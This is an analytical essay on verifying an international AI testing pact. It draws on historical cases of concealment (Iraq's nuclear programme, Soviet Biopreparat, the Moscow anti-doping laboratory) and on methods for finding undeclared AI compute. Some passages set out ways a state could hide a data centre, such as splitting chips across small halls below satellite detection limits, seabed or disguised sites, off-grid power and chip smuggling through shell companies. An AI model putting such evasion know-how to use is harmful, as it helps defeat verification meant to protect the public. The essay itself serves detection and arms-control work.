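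Just before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was still calling Iraq's respect for safeguards "exemplary" (Hymans, 2014). In November 1991, British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the IAEA's reports had shown no significant diversion of declared material, even though Iraq had got round the safeguards (Hansard, 1991). The reports were correct about declared material, but that question was too narrow. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq did plan to seize the reactor fuel for a bomb. Inspectors found the fuel still in place that November, and bombing interrupted the plan in January 1991.

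### What inspectors found after the war

The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare everything. According to Kay's account, relayed in Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq declared on 19 April 1991 that it had no forbidden nuclear material, then admitted eight days later to the material that the IAEA already knew about and to a peaceful research programme.

The first inspectors left for Baghdad on 14 May. IAEA staff recalled that every important building at Tuwaitha had taken a direct hit. At Tarmiya the team photographed large metal discs whose purpose it couldn't explain. A retired American engineer who had worked on calutrons recognised them as magnet parts. Around the same time, an Iraqi engineer who had fled to American forces described the programme, and laboratories found traces of enriched uranium on the clothes of foreign hostages whom Iraq had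 held at Tuwaitha. In late June inspectors caught the convoy of calutron parts, and on 7 July Iraq admitted the enrichment programme.

Intelligence agencies had missed most of this too. The US Air Force's study of the war reported that American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing began, whereas inspectors later found more than twenty. Investigators eventually concluded that Iraq could have made its first weapon by 1993. That was two years earlier than intelligence analysts had estimated, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 invasion. Satellites even missed the transfer of used reactor fuel to a farm outside Tuwaitha during the bombing. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first team, told PNNL, an American national laboratory, in an interview that his team learned of the farm only after long discussions with Iraqi officials.

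*Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (Pursuit, 2022) attributes the IAEA's failure in Iraq partly to its staff's habit of treating safeguards as a check on what states declared. Iraq had built a parallel set of nuclear facilities close to the declared ones.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's main response was the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must describe every building on its nuclear sites, nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors must usually give 24 hours' notice, but those already at a site can ask to enter any building there with two hours' notice or less. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium.

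The IAEA has argued that with these powers, and better use of published sources and other states' information, it would have learned much more about Iraq's intentions before the war. In its view, Iraq couldn't have hidden most of its work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is probably right, because calutron research leaves uranium dust. The argument is weaker for Tarmiya, which wasn't part of a declared nuclear site, so inspectors would first have needed a reason to ask about it.

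The protocol is also voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but Iran applied it for two periods without ratifying it and then stopped, and North Korea never accepted it. For a suspected site in a state without the protocol, the IAEA must rely on special inspections. Kelley (2023), who inspected in Iraq, argues in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the agency has in practice forfeited its right to demand these by hardly using it in fifty years. Kelley counts two minor exceptions, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Because a demand can cause a diplomatic crisis, the agency prefers informal "transparency visits", which the host can describe as voluntary.

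An AI pact should therefore give inspectors routine access to every building on a declared site, including any that the host calls offices or storage. B's easiest hiding place may be the hall next to the declared one, because the site already has power lines, cooling and a good reason for lorries to come and go.

### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its three official custodians, alongside the United States and Britain. The convention has no inspectors, and states still haven't agreed on any verification measures. In the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011), the verification research group VERTIC called verification the convention's missing component.

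The Soviet leadership expanded its biological weapons work while the convention was new. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for vaccines and other medicines. Biopreparat did make some medicines, but the defence ministry paid for much of its research and told it which diseases to turn into weapons. According to its deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), it employed about 30,000 people at some forty sites in the late 1980s.

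Biopreparat told outsiders that it worked on vaccines and pesticides, and it told many employees that they were working on defences against foreign germ weapons. Only a minority knew the real purpose. The secret was therefore safer than the size of the staff would suggest, because most employees could have told a foreigner only the cover story they believed.

Accidents gave outsiders a clue. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a large Soviet city, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists kept tissue samples. American intelligence suspected a weapons laboratory, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the US government consulted, thought the meat story plausible. In the early 1990s Meselson's own team mapped where the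 victims had been and found that nearly all had spent the day of the leak in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. Settling the cause of the accident had taken more than thirteen years.

### Two defectors and the visits between them

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, was the first senior insider to tell foreigners about the organisation. He defected to Britain in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, and described Biopreparat's size and its work on plague.

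A government's confirmation of its laboratory's claims is weak evidence if the laboratory drafted it. The United States and Britain protested privately to the Soviet Union on 15 May 1990. Slides by CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, describe how Alibek took the Soviet reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Biopreparat had written it with the government commission that oversaw military industry. Karpov told him, "I know who you are, and I know what you do", and added that he knew the document was untrue. The ministry sent it anyway. In his memoir, Alibek called the reply a lie from beginning to end.

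The two Western governments kept the dispute quiet, partly because they didn't want to weaken President Gorbachev. In January 1991 he let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites. The staff had been given months to clean up, under Alibek's direction. The visitors still saw fermenters far larger than the declared work needed and a steel chamber for testing how explosions spread germs. At an institute in Siberia an employee let slip that the staff worked with smallpox, although the World Health Organization had authorised only one Soviet laboratory, in Moscow, to keep the virus. The visitors left convinced that Pasechnik had told the truth. But their hosts had innocent explanations for each item, and the visitors might have accepted some of them without Pasechnik's account.

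In December 1991 Alibek joined the Soviet team that made the return visit to American sites. His superiors had always told him that the United States had a secret programme of its own, but he found old weapons facilities that had plainly been out of use for years. When colleagues tried to report that the Americans were cheating, he decided to leave. He moved to the United States in 1992 and told its government far more than Pasechnik could. Under a testing pact, B's engineers might likewise learn from visits to A's labs that A was complying, and some of them might then feel less loyal to a secret programme.

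### Why the trilateral visits stopped

In 1992 Russian President Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet programme had continued after 1975, and banned further work. That September Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to let each other visit non-military biological sites at any time. Visitors could go anywhere on a site, take samples, interview staff and make recordings. Visits to military sites would follow, on terms still to be negotiated.

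The three countries exchanged visits to civilian sites in 1993 and 1994. At Pokrov, east of Moscow, Western experts saw facilities for growing viruses in bunkers built to withstand attack. Their hosts said the plant made veterinary vaccines, which was true but didn't explain the bunkers. Russian experts visited plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer, which feared for its trade secrets.

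The visits never included the military laboratories. Russia insisted on strictly reciprocal access, and the three sides couldn't agree on the rules. Many of the Russian officials involved had worked in the old programme and had little reason to open its records. By about 1996 the process had lapsed, and the three main Russian military institutes have stayed closed to foreign inspectors.

The negotiators had made a broad promise about the easier sites and postponed the harder ones. The civilian visits then raised new suspicions on both sides, which made agreement on the military sites less likely. An AI pact that covers B's commercial labs first and leaves its army's data centres for later could stall at the same point. It would be safer to agree the rules for military sites before either side opens its first commercial lab to inspectors, even if those rules are narrower.

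### The laboratory that made positives vanish

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) approves laboratories that test athletes' urine. An athlete fills two bottles, A and B. The laboratory tests the A bottle and stores the B bottle, which has a tamper-evident cap, in case anyone disputes the result. In Russia, WADA depended on a single approved laboratory, in Moscow.

In 2016 WADA asked Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate. *The Independent Person Report* (McLaren, 2016) described how Russian officials hid positive drug tests. When a first test suggested a banned drug, the laboratory stopped work and sent the sample bottle's number to a go-between. The Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA) looked up the athlete's name. The deputy sports minister, Yuri Nagornykh, then replied with the code word "save" or "quarantine". If he replied "save", the laboratory entered a negative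 result in WADA's database and changed its own records to match. If he replied "quarantine", it finished the test properly.

McLaren's team catalogued 643 positive first tests that went through this system between late 2011 and August 2015, and considered that a minimum. The ministry's orders favoured Russians with medal prospects, but quarantined 88 per cent of the foreigners' positive tests. The laboratory therefore still reported some positives, which made its results look more normal than if it had reported none.

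At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, officials swapped the urine itself, because the earlier method wouldn't work with foreign experts in the laboratory. Selected athletes had frozen clean urine months earlier. At night, a staff member passed the athletes' sample bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. An officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, whose pass described him as a plumbing contractor, took the B bottles away and brought them back with the caps off. The laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, refilled them with clean urine, adding salt or water to match the density recorded on the athlete's form. By morning, the foreign staff had clean urine to test in genuine, correctly labelled bottles.

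McLaren concluded that the ministry directed the scheme and that the laboratory's staff had to take part. He also thought the scheme's design allowed officials to blame the laboratory alone if anyone discovered it. An earlier WADA inquiry had put the laboratory's staff at the centre of the cover-up. McLaren could not say whether the heads of the FSB or the state had approved the scheme. The sports minister, Vitaly Mutko, denied any state doping programme.

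### From whistleblowers to salt

The first exposure came in December 2014, when German television broadcast evidence from Vitaly Stepanov, a former RUSADA employee, and his wife Yuliya Stepanova, a runner. Stepanov had been writing to WADA since 2010, but WADA had no power to investigate such claims itself until 2015. One of its staff eventually put the couple in touch with a journalist. An insider's report can therefore go unused for years if the inspectorate has no authority to act on it.

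WADA then told the laboratory to keep its stored samples for collection. Rodchenkov's staff destroyed thousands that were old enough to discard under the rules, but 37 samples with falsely negative results remained. According to Rodchenkov, Nagornykh promised to send for the "magicians", and by the next morning someone had removed the caps. The laboratory refilled the bottles with whatever clean urine it could find.

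Rodchenkov fled to the United States in late 2015 and told his story to the New York Times the following May. He was a compromised witness because he had designed the athletes' steroid mixture, run the cover-up and, by his own account, worked for the FSB under a code name. McLaren still judged him truthful on these events because physical evidence matched what he described.

One test was particularly convincing. Rodchenkov had said that one of the Moscow bottles had never been opened. McLaren's team gave an expert in tool marks 13 bottles, including that one, without saying which it was. Under a microscope, the expert found scratches inside 12 of the caps and none inside the cap of the unopened bottle. Someone who knew that exactly one bottle was unopened would have had a 1 in 13 chance of guessing which.

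The urine also showed signs of the swap. Six of the Sochi samples that a London laboratory tested contained more salt than a healthy person's urine could. One Moscow bottle held urine from two different women. McLaren's second report, *WADA investigation of Sochi allegations*, added two samples from female ice hockey players that contained male DNA. The investigators chose many of the samples based on Rodchenkov's information, so little can be inferred from these counts about how common swapping was. The findings were also weaker evidence against individual athletes than against the scheme. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cancelled the Sochi penalties of 28 Russian athletes because it found too little evidence against each of them.

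### Two copies of one database

In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the laboratory's internal database for 2012 to 2015. It contained suspicious initial test results that the laboratory had never reported. To follow these up, WADA needed the original data, which was in a building that Russia's Investigative Committee had sealed for a criminal inquiry. WADA lifted RUSADA's suspension in September 2018 on condition that it received an authentic copy of the data by the end of the year.

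WADA's team finally copied the data in January 2019, and its experts compared it with the whistleblower's version. In the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency* (2020), three arbitrators described tampering with the laboratory's system. On 17 December 2018, the day WADA's team travelled to Moscow for a first attempt to copy the data, someone at the laboratory set the system's clock back to 2015, changed files, deleted at least 450 backups and overwrote the empty disk space to make earlier deletions unrecoverable. In January someone tried to reset the clock to 8 January but swapped the day and month, setting it to 1 August. More data was deleted while WADA's team was in the building.

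RUSADA accepted that the laboratory's system administrator had carried out this work, but called it maintenance. Russian experts had earlier said that he deleted the backups to free up space, but WADA's experts found that the disk was 93 per cent empty.

Somebody had also tampered with the staff's internal messages. Compared with the whistleblower's copy, the 2019 version had three altered messages, ten new ones and 25 missing ones. The new text made it look as if Rodchenkov and a colleague were faking positive tests to extort money from athletes. The missing messages incriminated another employee, who had given evidence against Rodchenkov.

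RUSADA objected that nobody could verify a copy from an anonymous whistleblower, and that WADA had withheld some of its files to protect the whistleblower's identity. Without relying on the copy, WADA's experts recovered deleted logs from the Moscow disks that still held the original wording of the three altered messages. The messages' serial numbers were out of order, and one replacement text was too long for the original's place on the disk, so the system had stored it in two pieces. The arbitrators held that this evidence alone proved tampering. Because the recovered logs matched the whistleblower's copy, they also trusted the copy on the other 35 messages.

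The arbitrators did not find that RUSADA had altered anything, but they held it responsible because it had accepted a duty to obtain authentic data, and because a government could otherwise escape all consequences by interfering itself. They imposed a two-year ban instead of the four years WADA wanted. According to Associated Press, they concluded that nobody would ever know how many athletes had cheated. RUSADA (2021) called the findings on the data flawed and one-sided, but did not appeal.

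Cryptographic commitments would have exposed most of the later tampering without a whistleblower. If the laboratory had sent WADA a cryptographic fingerprint of its database every night from 2012, the 2019 version would not have matched. But the staff also falsified results within days of the first test. To catch that, WADA would have needed a fingerprint of the raw readings as the instruments produced them, before anyone could ask the ministry what to do. The testing pact needs the same kind of fingerprint for raw safety-test results, because B's lab could ask its ministry about a bad result before recording it.

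### The three cases compared

| | Iraq | Soviet Union | Moscow laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew | Saddam Hussein's circle and the heads of the programme; thousands of staff knew parts | Political and military leaders and Biopreparat's managers; many staff knew only a cover story | The deputy sports minister, FSB officers, the laboratory's director and some staff |
| What outsiders saw | Declared fuel, all present | Nothing until 1991, then cleaned laboratories | Negative results, sealed bottles and an altered database |
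| What they missed | Enrichment in nearby buildings and at Tarmiya | Weapons work at dozens of sites | Hundreds of positive tests, and swapped urine |
| What first exposed it | Inspections after a lost war, helped by a defector | Pasechnik's defection | The Stepanovs' evidence on television |
| What confirmed it | Seized equipment and documents | The 1991 visits, Alibek and Yeltsin's admission | Scratches, salt, DNA and recovered files |
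| Time before exposure | About nine years | Over 14 years from the convention's start | About three years |

In all three cases, the discovery began more because of insiders or intelligence than because of routine inspection. Three cases are too few to support a general rule, but nine others are well known enough to add.

| What started the discovery | Cases |
|---|---|
| Insiders, exiles or intelligence | Soviet biological weapons (1989), the Moscow laboratory (2014), Taiwan's nuclear work (1988), Iran's plants at Natanz (2002) and Fordow (2009), Libya's nuclear programme (2003), Syria's reactor (2007) |
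| A mixture | Iraq's nuclear programme (1991) |
| Inspectors | North Korea's plutonium (1992), Iraq's biological weapons (1995) |
| The government's own disclosure | South Africa's bombs (1993), South Korea's enrichment experiments (2004) |

Seven of the twelve cases began with insiders, exiles or intelligence, so the claim holds narrowly on this list. A different choice of cases could change the count, and governments may conceal an intelligence source by letting someone else announce the discovery.

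Inspectors started two of the cases, and both depended on quantities that didn't match. In Iraq, UNSCOM learned from suppliers that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and Iraq couldn't account for 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced germ-warfare agents in bulk, but it still denied putting them into weapons. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected the next month, Iraq admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with these agents and handed over many more documents. The inspectors had already forced Iraq to admit that the programme existed before Kamel defected, though people often credit him with the whole discovery.

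South Korea's case is a small success for the Additional Protocol. In 2000, its scientists secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium. The government disclosed this while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, which required broader reporting than before and so made it riskier to stay silent.

### Why the count misleads

The list leaves out concealment that succeeded, which distorts any conclusion about how secrets come out. Suppose there are 20 secret programmes. Ten are careless, with a 20 per cent chance of exposure each year, and ten are careful, with a 2 per cent chance. After ten years, outsiders would have discovered about nine careless programmes and two careful ones. About nine would still be hidden, eight of them careful. Outsiders who judged only by the programmes they had discovered would wrongly conclude that most are careless and that few last a decade. South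 Africa built its bombs, dismantled them and destroyed most of the records before telling anyone. If its government had stayed silent, outsiders might still have only suspicions.

The list also understates the value of routine inspection, because it leaves out cheating that inspectors prevented. Iraq had bomb-grade fuel at Tuwaitha throughout the 1980s, yet it spent years and a great deal of money on calutrons before it tried to use the fuel, probably because inspectors would have noticed the fuel was gone. Inspections of B's declared chips could similarly be worthwhile even if they never found a violation, because to cheat, B would have to buy other chips, house them elsewhere and keep more people quiet.

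A list of exposed concealments also leaves out tips that turned out to be false. After the surprise of 1991, British intelligence tended to assume the worst about Iraq in its assessments, according to the Iraq Inquiry. Before the 2003 invasion, American officials relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whose story about mobile germ laboratories was false. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, by a member of the IAEA's team, argues that governments ignored better information from inspectors who had spent four months in the country. Good intelligence can also be incomplete. Kelley notes that Western agencies knew a lot about Libya's dealings with a Pakistani smuggling network, but all of them were surprised that Libya had drawings for a bomb.

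Tips and inspections work best together. The 1991 visitors knew what to look for because of Pasechnik's account, and McLaren knew which bottles to examine because of Rodchenkov's. In both cases, outsiders then found physical evidence that didn't depend on trusting the informant. An AI inspectorate would need the authority to act quickly on a tip, and records of its own to check the tip against.

Large secret projects do not necessarily leak. If Biopreparat averaged 15,000 employees over 15 years, it produced one senior defector per 225,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret AI project with 500 staff would produce one every 450 years. But the Moscow scheme involved far fewer people and lasted only about three years before the Stepanovs exposed it. The difference probably has less to do with the size of the project than with how many people understood what they were part of, and whether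 they could leave the country and find someone who would listen.

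## Finding an undeclared AI project

Suppose B's defence ministry gives its leading lab 30,000 chips in an undeclared building. Every job record, tap and meter at the declared site is genuine, but none covers the second site. To find it, A and the inspectorate need evidence that B's government doesn't fully control, such as a foreign factory's sales records or the heat leaving a roof. The ministry can interfere with much of this evidence, but most ways of hiding the site cost money and mean more people know about it.

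### Following the chips

Chip custody means tracking who holds each AI chip, from the factory until someone scraps it. This is easier because very few companies can make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and that only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that AI chips need. If inspectors record every new chip at those factories and follow it to a monitored site, they only have to search for chips made before the pact.

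Koopmanschap and Barten use counts by the research institute Epoch AI, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough to fill B's hidden building 33 times. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which deliberately covers only large sites, accounted for 15 per cent of the chips.

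Sales records mislead if someone lies about the buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China despite American export controls. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

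CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes chip sellers who used foreign shell companies and relabelled shipments as tea or toys. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese shopping sites. Boston Global Forum's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that American officials have secretly put location trackers in some shipments.

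A company that holds smuggled chips has a reason not to declare them even if it plans no forbidden run. A pact should therefore let each side declare such chips without penalty for the first few months. B would then find it much harder to explain any undeclared chips found later.

Custody records would be much less useful if B could make its own chips. Making the most advanced chips requires a machine that only the Dutch company ASML sells. OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West in AI* relays a Reuters report that former ASML engineers had built a prototype of this machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen by early 2025. Reuters learned of it while the prototype was still being tested, so even a closely guarded project can leak early. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now because it would be too large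 and complex. But B wouldn't need a secret factory if it could under-report what a known one produced, so inspectors would have to count the chips made at known factories too.

### Power, cooling and satellite pictures

According to Scher and Thiergart, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so B's 30,000 would need about 39 megawatts. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, and the cooling equipment is the easiest part of a data centre to recognise from above. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a 2,000-square-metre building would stand out.

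The table combines their descriptions with the time each site would need for a run of 10^26 operations, at the speed assumed for the testing pact.

| H100s at the site | Approximate power | What shows from outside | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts or more | Very large cooling plant and power lines | A month |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment unusual for the building's size | Nine and a half months |
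| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Eight years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts. They base this on one program that sorts satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

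One hidden hall of 30,000 chips would draw well over the limit, but ten halls of 3,000 would draw about 4 megawatts each, and analysts might miss all of them. Analysts using this limit will also catch less over time, because chips are becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart report that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continues for three years, B could match the computing power of its 30,000 H100s with newer chips that draw about 9.5 megawatts in total.

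All this assumes that B doesn't disguise the building. It might put the chips underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines another option, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Cooling would be easy, and thermal cameras would probably miss the site except in shallow, calm water. But the network between the chips needs constant repairs by hand, and B would need one of perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world that can lay a suitable power cable, all of which analysts can track. Teague and colleagues conclude that a buried or disguised site on land is more likely.

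Electricity records could expose a disguised data centre, because data centres draw almost the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings don't. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the American government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. B's government can also instruct the utility that owns the records, or B could generate the power itself. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state with a nuclear navy might be able to supply a large site without using the grid.

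### How large a hidden project could be

Koopmanschap and Barten think that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed Plan A, a verified deal between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips from customer records and visible sites. If that share applied to Epoch's 20.2 million, about 300,000 chips would remain untraced.

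In a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a commenter cites a higher figure, a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project. Part of the gap may come from the units, since one recent chip can equal several H100s. According to a reply in the same discussion, the figure also doesn't yet allow for the chance that someone finds the project. It is therefore an estimate of how much a state might try to hide, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten's range covers how much it might succeed in hiding at one site.

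In their Effective Altruism Forum summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox write that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That is plausible if the open projects keep growing. But the testing pact sets a fixed limit, which 100,000 hidden H100s would reach in a month.

These estimates give a size, but A also needs to find the project in time. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that detecting a forbidden run after the lab has trained and copied the model is informative but comes too late to serve as a warning. B's run takes 96 days, but preparing the building, buying the cooling plant and collecting the chips could easily take a year or more, so A's best chance of finding the project is before B switches on the chips.

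### Suppliers, staff and foreign intelligence

A data centre needs transformers, chillers and network switches as well as AI chips, and some of the suppliers will be abroad, where B can't order them to keep quiet. Customs and bank records might show a surge in purchases that no declared site explains. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests checking both, and says the obvious ways to evade these checks are shell companies and locally made chips. Most of this equipment would also have an innocent use in B's declared data centres.

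Researchers who disappear from view are another clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. This sign is weaker for AI because the leading labs already leave much of their research unpublished. B could also keep its researchers on the declared lab's payroll while they work part-time on the secret project.

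Some specialists are easier to track. If B wants to defeat monitoring devices at a declared site, it needs people who know how to attack hardware. One academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues said the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and another counted at least 200 serious ones in Europe. Inspectors might be able to interview most of the leading researchers. But B wouldn't need these specialists at a hidden site with no monitoring devices.

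Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, break into computers and recruit officials without B's permission. Baker and colleagues would leave this work to states, because an international agency with authority to spy would create new risks for everyone it inspected. A third country with a weak intelligence service could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to expose the other.

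That arrangement fails if the two powers decide to tolerate each other's cheating. Intelligence is also hard to use in public, because an agency that explains how it found a site may lose its source, and because some tips are wrong, as Curveball's were. A would do better to use a tip privately, to decide where to make one of the visits that an INF-style quota would allow without explanation.

### A whistleblower scheme inside the host state

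The people who work on or near B's project are best placed to expose it. Baker and colleagues set out a scheme for reaching them. B would accept the scheme as part of the pact, so talking to inspectors would be a normal part of the job.

**Contact** between employees and inspectors is the first difficulty, because encrypted messages don't protect an engineer whose computer is bugged or whose flat has a camera in it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that B periodically send its relevant employees to an inspector-guarded office near the lab. They all go, and all stay for the same length of time, so B can't tell from the visits who disclosed something. Two half-hour visits a year for 300 employees would take 300 hours of interviews, or about ten weeks' work for one interviewer. A company as large as TSMC, which has around 100,000 staff, could send just the employees most likely to know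 something.

B might send impostors or leave people off the list. The inspectors could compare the list with research papers and social media, ask questions that only someone in the job could answer, and check whether the lab has a normal number of staff for its size. An impostor could also report the deception.

These checks are weakest against a separate secret project, because B may never have declared the project's staff as AI workers. The scheme would reach those staff only indirectly, through former colleagues who wonder where they went or suppliers' employees who delivered chillers for the project.

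**Narrow questions** protect B's secrets. The two sides agree in advance what inspectors may ask, and B can ask its employees afterwards whether the inspectors asked for anything else. An employee may describe a suspected breach and say where to look, but may not hand over models, data or code.

An employee who has never heard of the secret project can still help to expose it. In one version of the scheme, B puts its declared records on a computer in a supervised room. The employee reads the parts about their own work while a representative of each side watches from where neither can see the screen. Suppose the records show that an engineer's team spent March on customer service, but the engineer remembers a training run. The engineer can tell the inspectors that the entry is false without revealing anything about the model. The inspectors keep only a cryptographic commitment to the records,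 which they use to check that B shows everyone the same ones.

Interviews can also catch people who don't mean to reveal anything, because people who have agreed on a story may contradict each other on details they didn't rehearse. Trained staff might lie well enough to avoid detection. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

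**Rewards** have worked in finance. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines their information leads to, and it awarded about 600 million dollars in 2023. A testing pact would produce no fines, so both sides would have to pay into a fund beforehand. Paying only for allegations that inspectors confirm would discourage invented ones. But an engineer who stays in B can't safely spend the money.

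**Protection from the state** is the hardest part to provide. Baker and colleagues mention asylum, which A could offer without B's consent, but the engineer's parents might still be in B. Leaving the country isn't always enough. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave a British newspaper photographs of Israel's secret nuclear site. He was already abroad, but Israeli agents lured him to Italy and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

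Informants would be safer if B never learned that anyone had talked. Inspectors could mix visits prompted by tips with visits to randomly chosen addresses, and wait a few weeks before acting on a tip if the evidence would survive that long. B would then have less reason to look for an informant when inspectors arrived at the right building.

### What the law lets an employee say

American law protects some whistleblowers, but generally only if they go to American authorities. A 2016 law lets employees disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report suspected lawbreaking. Since January 2026, California has protected certain staff at frontier AI developers who report catastrophic risks to state or federal authorities. Intelligence employees can take secret information to an inspector general or, under set procedures, to the intelligence committees in Congress. None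 of these rules lets anyone tell a foreign inspector about a classified project, and passing defence secrets to a foreign government can bring life imprisonment or, in some cases, the death penalty.

Chinese law is at least as strict. Illegally supplying state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation can bring a life sentence in especially serious cases and death in the most extreme. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, limits foreign travel by people who handle secrets, including for a time after they leave the job. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, also covers documents and data that concern national security, even if they are unclassified.

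A government that hides an AI project will probably classify it, which makes reporting the breach a crime. The pact would have to require both states to make such reports legal. The physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed similar national laws for nuclear disarmament, which would make it every citizen's right and duty to report violations. Washington and Beijing would be more likely to accept a narrower exemption, covering only answers given to agreed questions in the inspectors' office.

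A government that is already breaking the pact may break this promise too. But it would have to keep staff away from interviews or punish them afterwards, and inspectors who see the same staff twice a year would notice who had stopped coming.

### The chance of a leak

Suppose that n people know about B's project, and each has the same chance p of exposing it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

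**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If p is 0.2 per cent, a project with 300 insiders has a 45 per cent chance of leaking within a year, and one with 30 insiders has a 6 per cent chance. Half of projects with 300 insiders would leak within about 14 months, but it would take more than 11 years for half of those with 30 to leak.

The 0.2 per cent is only an assumption, and the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated much lower figures in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He based them on three American secrets that came out: the National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates of p ranged from about 0.0004 to about 0.025 per cent a year.

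| Yearly chance per insider | 30 insiders | 300 insiders | 3,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (assumed) | 6% | 45% | 99.8% |
| 0.025% (Grimes's highest) | 0.7% | 7% | 53% |
| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

There are two good objections to these estimates. Grimes counted everyone in an organisation as an insider, including all of the NSA's roughly 30,000 staff, most of whom can't have known about the surveillance. That biases p downward. He also used only secrets that came out, which biases p upward because the best-kept ones are missing.

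Biopreparat's one senior defector in 225,000 person-years also puts p at about 0.0004 per cent. If only one employee in ten knew the real purpose, p rises to 0.004 per cent, still far below 0.2. At the Moscow laboratory, one leak in three years makes p about 0.7 per cent if 50 people understood the scheme. The assumed 0.2 per cent lies between the Biopreparat and Moscow figures, and may be too high for a closed state where nobody can easily reach an inspector. The scheme proposed by Baker and colleagues is meant to raise p.

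The formula also treats insiders as independent, but one arrest may frighten everyone else into silence, or a quarrel may drive several people out at once. And a leak has to come early enough. At 0.2 per cent a year each, 300 insiders have only a 15 per cent chance of exposing the project during the 96-day run, so a scheme that reaches people while they are still preparing the site would be much more useful.

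### When AI does the research

Frontier models have taken many people to build. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. As AI systems take over more of the programming and research, a secret project could need fewer people, which would leave fewer potential informants.

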